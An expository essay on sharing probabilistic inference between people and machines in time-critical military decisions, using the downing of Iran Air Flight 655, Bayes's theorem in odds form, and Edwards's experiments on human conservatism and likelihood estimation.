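# Delegating probabilistic inference to machines in time-critical military decisions

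## The inference problem and the proposed division of labour

Probabilistic inference means judging, from uncertain reports, how probable each possible explanation of them is. In military command the explanations might be "an attack is under way" or "that radar contact is an airliner", and the reports come from radars, radios, intelligence services and lookouts, any of which may be wrong. Since the early 1960s psychologists and engineers have proposed sharing this work between people and computers. The psychologist Ward Edwards, in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (1966), a report to the United States Air Force, described a design in which people judge how strongly each report bears on each explanation and a computer combines their judgements by Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of new information. Other designs leave more to the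 person or give more to the machine, up to and including firing a weapon. Choosing between these designs is hardest when a commander has only minutes or seconds to decide, because nobody can then check every report.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its radar detected an aircraft 47 nautical miles away. The aircraft had just left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters and airliners shared, and was heading for the ship. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after he first became aware of a possible threat, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The ship fired two missiles and brought down Iran Air Flight 655, an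 Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai with about 290 people on board.

Captain Rogers had many reports, and several were wrong or ambiguous. An operator announced that the aircraft's transponder was sending a Mode II code, a military signal that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship's recorded data held only Mode III, which airliners use. Fogarty concluded that the operator had left his receiver trained on the airfield for almost ninety seconds while the aircraft moved away from it, and that the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's radio warnings went unanswered, but the pilot was climbing out and talking to two air traffic controllers, and was probably not listening to the distress frequency. In the last miles another operator called out that the aircraft was descending, when it had been climbing ever since take-off. After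 the engagement, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first described the plane as diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. One officer on the ship did jump up and say "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

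A decision is time-critical when the last moment at which acting would still help comes before anyone can resolve the doubtful reports. Aboard the *Vincennes*, the range of the weapons on both sides set that deadline. Crowe wrote that when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the captain was fast approaching a point of no return with his own missiles and was already within range of the missiles an Iranian attacker might have carried. The captain had planned to engage at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions typical of a fighter. The aircraft was flying at about 380 knots, or just over six nautical miles a minute, so waiting gave him perhaps a minute and a half more before the ship fired at 10 miles.

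Commanders in such a position, Crowe wrote, "have to go with the weight of evidence." Fogarty listed sixteen considerations on which the captain primarily based his decision, from the Mode II report to the memory of an Iraqi attack on another American ship the year before. Nobody on board had a procedure for deciding how much weight to give each consideration or for combining them.

### Bayes's theorem in odds form

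Probability theory supplies such a procedure. It begins with a list of hypotheses, which are mutually exclusive accounts of the situation, such as "hostile fighter" and "airliner". Each hypothesis has a probability. For a single aircraft, the probability cannot be a frequency, because the aircraft either is a fighter or is not. Edwards therefore used personal probability, which is the degree to which a somewhat idealised person believes a statement. He measured it by the sum that person would pay now for a reliable promise of one dollar if the statement proves true. In his example, an early-warning radar has just picked up an object that may be a missile or a satellite on its way into orbit.

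Let P(H) be the probability of hypothesis H before a report D arrives, and let P(D|H) be the probability of receiving that report if H is true. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of H after the report:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

The awkward term is P(D), the overall probability of getting the report at all. It disappears when one writes the theorem for two hypotheses, A and B, and divides one line by the other:

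P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last bracket holds the prior odds, which are how many times more probable A is than B before the report. The posterior odds, on the left, are the same comparison after the report. The likelihood ratio, in the middle, is how many times more probable the report is if A is true than if B is. The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so nobody has to screen out irrelevant reports. Because only the ratio matters, an officer who puts both P(D|A) and P(D|B) at twice their proper value still gets the same posterior odds.

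When several reports arrive, the posterior odds after one become the prior odds for the next. Taking logarithms turns the chain of multiplications into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log L₁ + log L₂ + … + log Lₙ

Here each L is the likelihood ratio of one report. In log odds, Crowe's "weight of evidence" is literal, because reports for A add to the total, reports for B subtract from it, and their order does not matter. This simple sum requires the reports to be conditionally independent, meaning that once the true hypothesis is known, one report gives no further information about another. Crowe noted that three other members of the watch had supported the report of descent, though perhaps not independently. Adding their agreement as three further items would count much of the same evidence again.

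The following example uses invented numbers, not estimates for Flight 655, to show the size of the effects. Suppose that before any report about this contact, a fighter is one-twentieth as probable as an airliner, so the prior odds of a fighter are 0.05.

| Report | Probability if fighter | Probability if airliner | Likelihood ratio | Log₁₀ of ratio | Odds after report | Probability of fighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
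| No answer to warnings | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | +0.48 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| "Mode II code" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | +1.00 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| "Descending" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | +0.78 | 9 | 0.90 |

The log prior odds are −1.30 and the three reports add 2.26, for a total of 0.95 (allowing for rounding), or odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a fighter. No single report comes close to settling the matter, but together they raise the probability of a fighter from about 5 per cent to 90 per cent.

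The table gives the probabilities of reports, which can be false. An airliner does not send Mode II codes, but its entry is 0.05 rather than zero because an operator may pick up a stray signal from another source. Ignoring that possibility would give the report far too much weight. A wrong report also gives a wrong answer even when the arithmetic is correct. If the operator had correctly called out "climbing", which under the same assumptions has a probability of 0.40 for a fighter and 0.90 for an airliner, the third ratio would have been 0.44 and the final probability of a fighter 40 per cent.

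The result also depends on the prior odds, especially when there is little time to collect data. With prior odds of 1 to 200 instead of 1 to 20, the same three reports leave the probability of a fighter at 47 per cent. Edwards thought that the choice of prior odds in a military system hardly mattered, provided it was not extreme, because incoming data would outweigh it within, say, five minutes. That may hold for a warning centre that watches a stream of data all day, but it is a much less safe assumption for a ship that has under four minutes and a handful of reports. Several of the captain's sixteen considerations, such as the intelligence warnings for the holiday weekend and the recent fighting, concerned the general situation more than this aircraft, so they belong in the prior odds.

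### Edwards's proposal

Kaplan and Newman's *A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)* (1963), one of the first independent trials of the idea, credited Edwards with proposing this class of systems in 1962. Its military problem was to work out from where nuclear bombs had burst whether an enemy was aiming at military, industrial or civilian targets. Each of the three hypotheses could start at a probability of one third. For every burst, a person would judge how probable that location was under each hypothesis, and the computer would revise all three probabilities and use them as the starting point for the next burst.

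Edwards called the design a probabilistic information processing system, or PIP. Ordinarily, an officer looks at all the evidence and judges how probable an attack is. In a PIP, he judges how probable a single report would be if an attack were coming, and how probable it would be if one were not. Edwards and Phillips (1964) expressed this idea in their title, *Man as Transducer for Probabilities in Bayesian Command and Control Systems*, which compares the person to an instrument that converts a report into a number.

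Edwards's block diagram shows a much simplified part of the work of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Data flow through the diagram as follows.

Sensor returns go first to the interpreters, operators who remove what is obviously irrelevant and put the rest into a standard format. Edwards saw no need for people at this stage if automatic methods would serve, and he preferred to do most of the filtering at the sensor site. The cleaned data go to the likelihood estimators, whom he considered central to the system. They must know the source and the hypotheses and understand what a likelihood ratio is. Their estimates go to the Bayesian processor, a digital computer that holds the current odds, revises them with each new estimate, and displays the result. A commander with long experience and knowledge of the enemy's intentions, tactics and capabilities watches the display,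 and he can reject the computer's output if it is absurd given what he knows. Edwards described this as a sort of veto and hoped that the commander would seldom or never use it. He also conceded that one might treat the commander as just another source of information.

One line in the diagram, from the display back to the likelihood estimators, has a question mark. The estimators could use the system's current opinion to interpret new data, but Edwards saw a danger that they might follow the trend on the display and neglect the new report. He pointed out that they could work without the display, since they need only the report and the list of hypotheses.

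Edwards kept people in the process because he thought calculation could answer only some questions. It was enough, for example, to work out how likely it is that nothing is there when a radar network shows thirty events of low reliability and one of high. He did not think it could show how likely Russia would be to have launched 25 reconnaissance satellites in three days if it planned to attack within the hour, since no table of past cases exists for that. He argued that any commander who interprets such news already makes this judgement implicitly, and that a PIP only requires it to be made explicitly and in small pieces.

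Each judgement is small, but the system needs many of them. With five hypotheses and 100 reports, the estimators must supply 400 likelihood ratios. If the *Vincennes* had used such a system with two hypotheses and treated all sixteen considerations as fresh reports, its officers would have had to supply one ratio about every fourteen seconds during a gun battle. A PIP used over so short an interval would need many of its ratios estimated in advance.

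### Thirteen steps

Edwards wanted most of the work done in advance. He broke a military decision into thirteen steps and marked who should perform each one and when, using "now" to mean during the emergency itself.

| Step | Performed by | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognise that there is a decision to make | People | Ahead of time |
| 2. List the available acts | People | Ahead of time |
| 3. List the states of the world that affect the payoffs | People | Ahead of time |
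| 4. List the kinds of value at stake | People | Ahead of time |
| 5. Judge each outcome on each kind of value | People | Ahead of time |
| 6. Combine those values into a payoff table | Machines | Ahead of time |
| 7. Choose information sources that can tell the states apart | People | Ahead of time |
| 8. Collect data | Both | Now |
| 9. Filter, format and display data | Both | Now |
| 10. Estimate likelihood ratios | People | Now |
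| 11. Aggregate them into posterior probabilities | Machines | Now |
| 12. Choose the act with the highest expected value | Machines | Now |
| 13. Carry out the decision | Both | Now |

The proposed division of labour assigns seven of the thirteen steps to people alone. Six of these come before the emergency, and the other, step ten, comes after it begins.

Edwards argued that a machine should do step 11, the aggregation, because once the likelihoods are given, "only arithmetic is required", and he saw no sense in having people do arithmetic with a machine at hand. This argument holds no matter how well people combine evidence. His second argument depends on experiments in which people showed conservatism, revising their opinions less than Bayes's theorem requires. For step 12 he relied on studies of gambling, which had convinced him that people perceive displayed probabilities accurately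 but misuse them when they choose, because they like some probabilities better than others and will overpay to bet at the ones they prefer.

An important weakness of the scheme in the table is that it depends on the people who do steps 2 and 3. A PIP can weigh only the hypotheses that someone has thought of, and it cannot invent an act. Edwards wanted every list of hypotheses to leave room for "some other explanation", but it is hard to say how probable a report would be under an explanation nobody has specified. His informal remedy was for someone to keep asking whether any of the listed hypotheses fits the facts well enough. Flight 655 illustrates the difficulty, since Fogarty's list includes a possible suicide attack, and an airliner on a suicide mission is neither a fighter nor an ordinary airliner.

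### Diagnosis and action

Steps 10 and 11 produce a diagnosis, a statement of how probable each account of the situation is. Step 12 turns to what to do about it, and for that one also needs to know what is at stake. If w is the payoff of an act when a given hypothesis is true, the expected value of the act is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the posterior probabilities:

Expected value of act j = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ|D) × wᵢⱼ

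The rule is to choose the act with the largest expected utility. In the worked example, the diagnosis was a 90 per cent probability of a fighter. Whether that justifies firing depends on how the loss of a ship compares with the loss of an airliner, and on what else the captain could do, such as warn again or wait. The comparison of losses sets an action threshold. Two officers could agree on the 90 per cent and disagree about firing. Edwards concluded that one should assess a diagnostic system separately from the method of choosing acts. He added that diagnosis is futile unless somebody might act on it.

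Military practice does not always separate the probability that a contact is hostile from the decision about how to treat it. The *Vincennes* watch first entered the contact as "unknown, assumed enemy". Crowe argued that the mistaken F-14 label had probably changed little, because the captain had to treat the aircraft as he would an F-14 as long as it remained a possible hostile. On that reading, the label recorded how the crew had to act without specifying how likely the contact was to be a fighter. A system that displays posterior odds would at least show that likelihood separately.

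### Four degrees of delegation

Arrangements for sharing the work between people and machines fall roughly into four degrees.

1. **The person does everything.** Machines may collect and display data, but the combining happens in somebody's head. Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, complained that command systems with highly sophisticated sensors still used the technique of Alexander the Great, which was to show the information to the commander and let him decide. The *Vincennes* worked in this way more than twenty years later. Its Aegis combat system could track many targets at once, but Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify a type of aircraft.

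2. **The person estimates and the machine aggregates.** This is the PIP. People supply the likelihood ratios and the computer supplies the posterior odds.

3. **The machine does both and a person approves.** The computer derives the likelihoods itself, from sensor models or records of past cases, and combines them. A person accepts or rejects the result before anything follows from it.

4. **The machine also acts.** It carries out the chosen act without waiting for approval, though somebody may be watching and able to stop it.

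Engineers say a human is in the loop when a person must supply a judgement or an approval before the system's output takes effect. The term covers both the second degree, where the person provides the evidence, and the third, where the person checks a conclusion.

The scale is a simplification, and Edwards's own scheme does not fit it neatly. In *Probabilistic information processing systems*, Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968) allowed a PIP's output either to guide a human decision or to go straight into a payoff table that yields the decision. Under the second option, people estimate the likelihoods but the machine chooses the act.

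Flight 655 shows why the difference between the second and third degrees matters. Under the second, someone who believed the mistaken report of descent could still have given the computer a likelihood ratio for it. Under the third, the computer could have taken the altitude from its own track, which showed a steady climb. Fogarty thought that the captain might not have fired had he relied solely on the data in the ship's command system. But those data did not identify the aircraft either, and Crowe held that the sensors gave no clear indication that it was not an F-14. Even with the right altitude, the computer would still have needed sound likelihoods for the rest of the evidence.

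## How people combine evidence without help

Edwards's evidence that people combine reports badly came mainly from laboratory experiments at the University of Michigan in the early 1960s. Students saw evidence piece by piece and estimated the probability of each explanation, and the experimenters compared these estimates with those given by Bayes's theorem. The usual error was conservatism, which meant that students revised their estimates in the right direction but by too little.

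### Bags of poker chips

Lawrence Phillips and Edwards looked for the simplest task that required Bayes's theorem. They told students about a set of bags, each holding 1,000 poker chips. In some bags 60 per cent of the chips were blue and 40 per cent red, and in the others the proportions were reversed. The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew chips from it one at a time, putting each back before drawing the next. After every draw the student estimated the probability that the bag was mostly blue.

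A blue chip is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable from a mostly blue bag as from a mostly red one, and a red chip is 1.5 times as probable the other way. One red chip therefore cancels one blue chip, and only the difference between the two counts matters. If p is the share of the commoner colour, the likelihood ratio of the whole sample is

L = [p / (1 − p)]^(blue − red)

When blue chips outnumber red by 25, L is about 25,000. A student who began at even odds should then give a probability above 0.9999. Edwards reported that, for differences this large, students gave estimates between 0.80 and 0.90, which are odds of only 4 to 1 and 9 to 1.

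An earlier run with five students showed how regular the error was. With 70–30 bags, four of the five gave the answers that Bayes's theorem would give for bags somewhere between 50–50 and 56–44. Edwards and his colleagues found that a simple formula fitted such data:

posterior odds = L^c × prior odds

The exponent c is the accuracy ratio. It equals 1 for someone who follows Bayes's theorem and is less than 1 for someone conservative. In log odds, each report counts for the fraction c of its proper weight, so at c = 0.5 a report worth 9 to 1 counts as 3 to 1. Typical values for 70–30 bags ran from 0.2 to 0.6. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, a review that dates from 1968, Edwards (2013) wrote that people need between two and five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation warrants. A commander this conservative would lose time waiting for two to five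 times as many reports before he felt as sure as he should.

### Radar screens and battle maps

A warning centre has to consider more than two hypotheses. Phillips, William Hays and Edwards asked five engineering students to imagine they were monitoring the output of a large radar system, which was detecting an enemy attack, friendly activity, a meteor shower or an enemy attempt to fool it. Dots on a circular map showed where the detected objects would land. Charts gave the probability of a dot in each of the map's twelve sectors under each hypothesis. The students set four levers to show how probable they thought each hypothesis was. Each student worked through 64 sequences of fifteen displays, which took between 14 and 25 hours.

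When Bayes's theorem gave a probability of 0.95, the students estimated between 0.50 and 0.75, and when it gave 0.01, they might estimate 0.15. The settings of the four levers did not have to add up to one, and for four of the five students the total grew as dots accumulated. When a new dot favoured one hypothesis, they raised its lever more readily than they lowered the others. An officer who reasoned this way could become more confident in the attack hypothesis without becoming less confident in the meteor hypothesis.

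Harold Dale then tested whether enough evidence would make people confident. He gave 64 male students sixty reports each. Half the students played an intelligence officer who had to distinguish between a frontal attack, a flank attack, a parachute attack and a pincer movement, using an agent's sightings and intercepted radio activity. The other half had the same problem in abstract form, with coded matchsticks that came from one of four imaginary urns. Everyone had charts of the probabilities, a pencil and paper, and 100 metal washers to distribute over four pegs, one for each hypothesis.

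According to the charted probabilities, the sixty reports made the true hypothesis more than 4,000 times as probable as its nearest rival. The students gave it an average of 73 per cent in the military version and 71 per cent in the abstract one. They knew which hypothesis the evidence favoured, since all but one ended with the most washers on its peg, and 13 put all 100 there. Others hardly changed their estimates. One student remarked, "Getting mighty high!" after reaching 38 per cent in 37 reports, when the correct figure was 98 per cent.

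Students also made errors that the average does not show. After three reports, when the correct probabilities of the four hypotheses were still well apart, 73 per cent of the students had identified the most probable one, but only 34 per cent had ranked all four correctly. When the first ten reports happened to match one of the charts exactly, some students took this as proof and put all their washers on that hypothesis, although its probability was only 0.80 or 0.86.

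### Three explanations of conservatism

People might underestimate the strength of each report as evidence. A PIP would not fix that, because the same people would supply its likelihood ratios. They might instead judge each report well but combine the reports badly, in which case having a computer combine them removes the error. Or they might hold the right opinion but avoid extreme numbers when they state it. A better answer scale would then be enough, and a commander who never had to name a probability might decide quite well unaided.

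Mary Ann Swain and Edwards tested whether people's estimates are conservative because they avoid extreme numbers. People may dislike approaching either end of a probability scale, which stops at zero and one, whereas odds can rise without limit. Fifteen students did the task with 70–30 bags. Five distributed washers to show probabilities, and their accuracy ratios lay between 0.15 and 0.31. The five who stated odds aloud had a group ratio of 0.31, and the five who set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds had 0.35. Using odds reduced the conservatism a little, but most of it remained.

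It is harder to tell whether people misjudge each item of evidence or combine the items wrongly, because in most of these experiments nobody asked the students how strong they thought a single item was. Phillips did ask, in a doctoral experiment that Edwards included in his 1966 report. His subjects were six editors of the Michigan student newspaper. A computer had counted how often each of 30 two-letter combinations, or bigrams, began and ended the words in each man's editorials. TH, for example, was about twelve times as common at the beginning of a word as at the end. The editors did not see the counts, but they knew their own writing from long experience, much as an officer knows an adversary without a table of frequencies.

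Each editor first judged every bigram separately, saying whether it was more common at the beginning or the end of his words and by what factor. These answers are likelihood ratios. He then imagined one bag filled with his beginning bigrams and another filled with his ending bigrams. Phillips told him that a coin toss had chosen one of the bags, showed him ten bigrams drawn from it, and asked for the odds after each draw. After forty such sequences, the editor judged the single bigrams again.

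Phillips could now compare three sets of odds. The first set was the correct odds, which he calculated from the computer's counts. He calculated the second by applying Bayes's theorem to the editor's likelihood ratios, as a PIP would. The third was the odds the editor had stated directly. The second and third sets should agree if people only misjudge single items, and the first and second should agree if people only combine items badly.

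The odds the editors stated directly were extremely conservative, at about one-twentieth of the correct odds for sequences from the beginning bag and less than one-thousandth for sequences from the ending bag. The odds calculated from the editors' own ratios fell between the stated odds and the correct ones, so both explanations were partly right. Five of the six editors underrated the bigrams even when judging them singly, and five of the six gave them less weight during the sequences than their separate judgements implied. Most of the editors watched for TH and HE and treated nearly every other bigram as uninformative.

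This result is weaker support for delegation than it appears, because it emerged only after Phillips had corrected the editors' ratios. All six editors tended to overrate how often bigrams came at the beginning of words. One editor's ratios in the second round were too high by a factor of about 1.32. This error is small in a single judgement, but Bayes's theorem multiplies the ratios, so over ten bigrams it grows to a factor of 16. Before the correction, one set of calculated odds favoured the wrong bag and another was more extreme than the correct odds. Phillips could measure the bias and divide it out because he had the true counts, which a command post would lack for most of its evidence.

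Edwards later judged that poor combination of evidence was "a major, probably the major, cause" of conservatism. Phillips's data are compatible with that, but they come from only six editors, whose individual results varied widely.

Conservatism may also be a sensible habit that leads to errors in laboratory tasks. Phillips, Hays and Edwards suggested that people learn to resist evidence because the world changes after they collect it, and that they discount similar reports because such reports often repeat the same fact. Some of Dale's students distrusted the charts for a military reason. One held back because "an enemy wouldn't display all that clear a picture of his movements." If he was right about the enemy, the likelihood ratios on the charts were too large and his caution was correct. This defence could apply to many reports that reach a real headquarters, though not to poker-chip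 tasks, where everyone can agree on the probabilities.

### Neglect of base rates

Around 1973 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described what looks like the opposite failing. They argued that people judge by the evidence about the particular case and ignore base rates (how common something is in general), which in Bayesian terms means neglecting the prior odds. Someone who does this will overreact to a report of a rare event. For air defence this is the more alarming of the two errors, because most aircraft near an airfield used by airliners are not attacking.

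Their best-known example concerns a hit-and-run accident at night in a city with blue and green cabs. Blue cabs cause 15 per cent of night-time accidents, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time says the cab was blue. The prior odds are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the probability that the cab was blue is only 41 per cent, even though the witness is fairly reliable.

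*Bayesian Inference and Human Inference* (2016), a textbook chapter, describes an experiment in which people judged many versions of this problem, with base rates from 15 to 85 per cent and with better and worse witnesses. Their average judgements for the better witness were as follows.

| Blue cabs' share of accidents | Witness says | Bayes's theorem | Average judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Blue | 96% | 78% |
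| 85% | Green | 58% | 48% |
| 15% | Blue | 41% | 53% |
| 15% | Green | 4% | 32% |

The same people were conservative and gave too little weight to base rates. When the base rate and the witness agreed, in the first and last rows, their judgements were not extreme enough. When the two conflicted, they sided with the witness even though the base rate was the stronger evidence. Their judgements still rose and fell with the base rate, so they did not ignore it. The chapter attributes the claim that people ignore base rates completely to experiments in which different groups saw different base rates, and comparisons between such groups can mislead. But an officer on watch usually faces one contact and one base rate, so his position is closer to that of a person in those experiments, who saw only one base rate.

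One can describe both errors by giving the prior odds their own exponent, a:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + c × log L

A rough fit to the four averages in the table gives a ≈ 0.26 and c ≈ 0.40. Both are below 1, so people underweight both the base rate and the witness, and they underweight the base rate more. Applying these values to the invented aircraft example, which has prior odds of 1 to 20, illustrates their possible combined effect.

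| Reports received | Probability of fighter by Bayes's theorem | With the cab judges' weights |
|---|---|---|
| No answer to warnings | 13% | 42% |
| And "Mode II code" | 60% | 64% |
| And "Descending" | 90% | 79% |

Nobody has shown that naval officers weigh radar reports the way these people weighed taxi witnesses, and the fit is crude because it uses averages of many people's probabilities. But the table shows that the same habits can make someone far too alarmed after one report and not alarmed enough after three.

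Even this formula does not fit the cab data. Judgements followed the base rate more steeply when there was no witness, so steeply that they crossed the judgements made with some of the witnesses. At some base rates, then, adding a witness's report moved the average judgement in the opposite direction to the one the report supported. No positive weights on log odds can produce that reversal. It would happen if people averaged the evidence instead of adding it up, because a weak report in favour of a strong opinion would then weaken the opinion.

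### Weak and strong evidence

The early experimenters had already found conditions in which people overreacted. Phillips and Edwards varied the contents of the bags and had twelve students give odds on a logarithmic scale. The last column below applies each accuracy ratio to the true value of a chip to show how much weight the students in effect gave a chip.

| Bags | True likelihood ratio of one chip | Accuracy ratio | Ratio in effect used |
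|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 1.22 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| 70–30 | 2.33 | 0.52 | 1.55 |
| 85–15 | 5.67 | 0.32 | 1.74 |

The true ratio more than quadruples from the first row to the last, while the ratio the students used rises by less than a third. They made nearly the same adjustment however strong the evidence from a chip was, which was too much for the weakest evidence and far too little for the strongest. Dale saw something similar when he watched his students move their washers. Several usually moved five at a time, and others moved just one.

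Melvin Guyer and Edwards set out to produce overreaction. Twenty students played a war game with two sets of messages. In one set, a message could be four times as probable under one form of attack as under another. In the other, the probabilities all lay between 0.19 and 0.22, so the messages were nearly worthless as evidence. Students who received the strong messages first later overreacted to the weak ones. Those who began with the weak messages did not, and most of them slightly underestimated the probability of the favoured hypothesis. The most likely reason is that the students got used to changing their estimates by a certain amount and kept doing so. If so, an officer's response to a doubtful radar return would depend partly on what he had dealt with earlier in the watch.

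Andries Sanders found an exception to this pattern, in which students did better with stronger evidence. Sanders showed them whole samples from 60–40 bags, such as 12 blue chips and 7 red, and had them bid points for a bet on the outcome. Their accuracy ratio was around 0.7 when the numbers of blue and red chips differed only slightly, and reached 1 or more when the difference was at least seven. Edwards left open whether the improvement was real, because nothing similar appeared in two further runs in which students saw the chips one at a time.

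### Unhurried judgements

These experiments give little guidance on the effect of a deadline, because the students worked at their own pace. Dale told his students that reports might arrive quickly in a real military situation but that they could take as long as they liked in the experiment. They took an average of 53 minutes over sixty reports, or nearly a minute for each. The fastest student took 19 minutes, whereas the *Vincennes* watch had less than four minutes in total.

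People combined evidence poorly even with ample time and a pencil, so hurry cannot explain their errors. This does not show that haste would make them more conservative. A hurried officer might adjust his estimate by a fixed amount for each report, and so overreact to weak reports and underreact to strong ones. Or he might rely on one striking report and ignore the rest, as the editors tended to do with TH and HE. Dale also found that 39 of his 64 students gave more weight to early reports than to recent ones, while 17 did the reverse. If people still favor early reports under pressure, a watch will be slow to give up its first identification of a contact, and a short engagement leaves few later reports to correct it.

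### Correcting the commander's estimate

If conservatism were constant, people would not need to estimate likelihood ratios one by one. A commander could form an overall opinion in the usual way, and a machine could correct it by making it more extreme. With even prior odds and an accuracy ratio of 0.5, the machine would square the commander's odds, turning 9 to 1 into 81 to 1. This would be quicker than a PIP, which is a serious advantage when time is short.

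In the chip experiments, a correction tuned to one strength of evidence fails at others. The correction for 70–30 bags divides a student's log odds by 0.52. With 85–15 bags, that would raise the accuracy ratio only from 0.32 to 0.62. With 55–45 bags, it would raise the ratio from 1.42 to 2.7, making people who already overreacted appear almost certain on very little evidence. To vary the correction with the strength of the evidence, the machine would need the likelihood ratio of each report, and with those ratios it could apply Bayes's theorem directly.

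People also differ too much for one correction to suit everybody. When Phillips trained his six editors on poker chips, their accuracy ratios ranged from 0.27 to 2.27, and one man overreacted with every kind of bag. Stretching someone's probabilities also can't repair a wrong ranking, because it leaves the hypotheses in the same order, and most of Dale's students had the ranking wrong after three reports. A separate correction for each officer might work where the same people judge the same kind of contact hundreds of times and later learn the truth, but surprise attacks are too rare to provide that many cases.

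There is still a case for machine aggregation, because a machine gives the same total for the same set of ratios, whatever their order and whoever is on watch. Edwards put more weight on correcting people's caution, but people are not always too cautious. The value of a machine's consistency depends on why people overreact to weak evidence. If they overrate each weak report on its own, a PIP will multiply the error. Twenty chips with a likelihood ratio of 1.22 each justify odds of about 55 to 1, but estimating each ratio at 1.33 gives about 300 to 1. Phillips and Edwards did not ask their students to judge single chips, so their figures cannot show whether the students overrated each chip or made the error in combining them.

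## Getting likelihood estimates from people

A PIP can be no better than the likelihood ratios that people put into it. In the mid-1960s Edwards's team built a simulated warning centre, partly to learn how to get these ratios from people. The scenario was set in the basement of the Pentagon in April 1975, in an invented world with six major powers. Students read reports from an early-warning radar, an intelligence service and photographic satellites, and judged how each report bore on six hypotheses. Four were that a specific attack would come within 30 days, such as a Chinese attack on Japan. The fifth was that some other major conflict was about to break out, and the sixth was that peace would continue.

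### Why Edwards asked for ratios

The team first planned to ask people for P(D|H), the probability of a report under a single hypothesis. Six of the experimenters tried to estimate this for all 777 reports they had written and could not. The more detail a report contains, the less probable that exact report becomes, whether or not the detail matters. In Edwards's example, an agent reports that the cake at a diplomatic reception carried a flag surrounded by candied flowers. If the agent writes "edelweiss" instead of "flowers", the report is less probable under every hypothesis but no more informative about the chance of war.

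Suppose the irrelevant detail has probability r whichever hypothesis is true. In a ratio it cancels:

[r × P(D|A)] / [r × P(D|B)] = P(D|A) / P(D|B)

People who estimate the likelihood ratio instead of P(D|A) alone don't have to guess whether r, the probability of the irrelevant details, is one in ten or one in a thousand. But they must still decide which details are irrelevant, because r cancels only if it is the same under both hypotheses.

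Six hypotheses form fifteen pairs. The students compared only the five pairs that paired a form of war with peace, because the ratios for the other ten can be found by division. For example, if a report is three times as probable under an attack on Japan as under peace, and 1.5 times as probable under an attack on Europe as under peace, then it is twice as probable under an attack on Japan as under an attack on Europe.

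### From the report to the recorded number

A slide showed the student a report, for example that two squadrons of submarines had left Vladivostok and submerged, probably on exercise, though the force was unusually large. For each of five pairs of hypotheses, such as a joint Russian and Chinese attack on North America versus continued peace, he judged which one made the report more likely and how many times more likely. He recorded the direction with a switch and the number with a lever. He then pressed a button, and the computer stored the ratios and brought up the next slide, provided that a minute had passed.

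The levers moved along logarithmic scales, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications. On a scale from 1 to 10, the distance from 1 to 2 was the same as from 5 to 10, about 30 per cent of the length. Most of the informative ratios fell between 1 and 2, which an evenly spaced scale would have squeezed into a ninth of its length. A knob extended the range in tenfold steps up to a million, but no likelihood estimator used the higher ranges. A screen above the levers converted the settings into probabilities, assuming that all six hypotheses had been equally probable beforehand. The student could therefore see what his settings implied about the current report, but not the probabilities the system had calculated from all the reports so far.

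The students also had to learn to treat each pair of hypotheses as the only two possibilities. If Russian troops have crossed the border of the United Arab Republic in force, the obvious explanation is an attack on that country. But a student comparing an attack on North America with peace had to set that explanation aside and judge only which of his two hypotheses made the crossing more likely. He also had to ignore how plausible an attack on North America seemed, because that belongs in the prior odds. An estimator who lets it influence his ratios counts it again with every report.

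The hypothesis of "some other major conflict" did not fit this procedure well. It covers several possible conflicts, so the probability of a report under it is an average, weighted by how probable each of those conflicts currently is:

P(D|other) = Σₖ P(D|Hₖ) × P(Hₖ|other)

Suppose "other" covers only a European revolution, under which a report has a probability of 0.5, and a war between Russia and China, under which the probability is 0.1. If the revolution accounts for 10 per cent of "other", the report's probability under "other" is 0.14. If later evidence raises that share to 90 per cent, the probability rises to 0.46, and the report's likelihood ratio for "other" against peace more than triples. Edwards's team explained this to the students in words and thought the students "seemed to catch on finally". The students had no list of the conflicts the experimenters had in mind.

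### Repeatability

The students had spent about ten hours learning the history of the invented world and its sensors, and about six more on their own task. Edwards used 206 of the reports in more than one scenario to see whether the students judged consistently. Across all the groups, 27 of the 34 students had an average standard deviation on repeated reports below 0.0115 in base-10 logarithms, or a factor of less than 1.03.

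This overstates how consistent the likelihood estimators were on informative reports. About 90 per cent of their ratios lay within a factor of 1.1 of neutral, and someone who answers 1 both times counts as perfectly consistent. Edwards did not give the spread for informative reports separately. Consistent estimates can also be wrong. Phillips's newspaper editors overrated how often letter pairs began words, and they could have passed this test by making the same error every time.

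### Showing estimators the current odds

Edwards had put a question mark beside the line in his diagram that would let estimators see the system's current opinion. He tested this feature with eleven of the 34 students, all of whom now gave likelihood ratios. Six saw a running display that began at 50 per cent for peace and 10 per cent for each other hypothesis. The percentages changed as the students moved the levers, and the result after each report became the starting point for the next. The other five saw only what the current report would imply alone. All eleven repeated the training scenario and then worked through nine scenarios of 60 reports each. Edwards had made seven of these nine more informative by replacing up to ten peaceful or uninformative reports in each.

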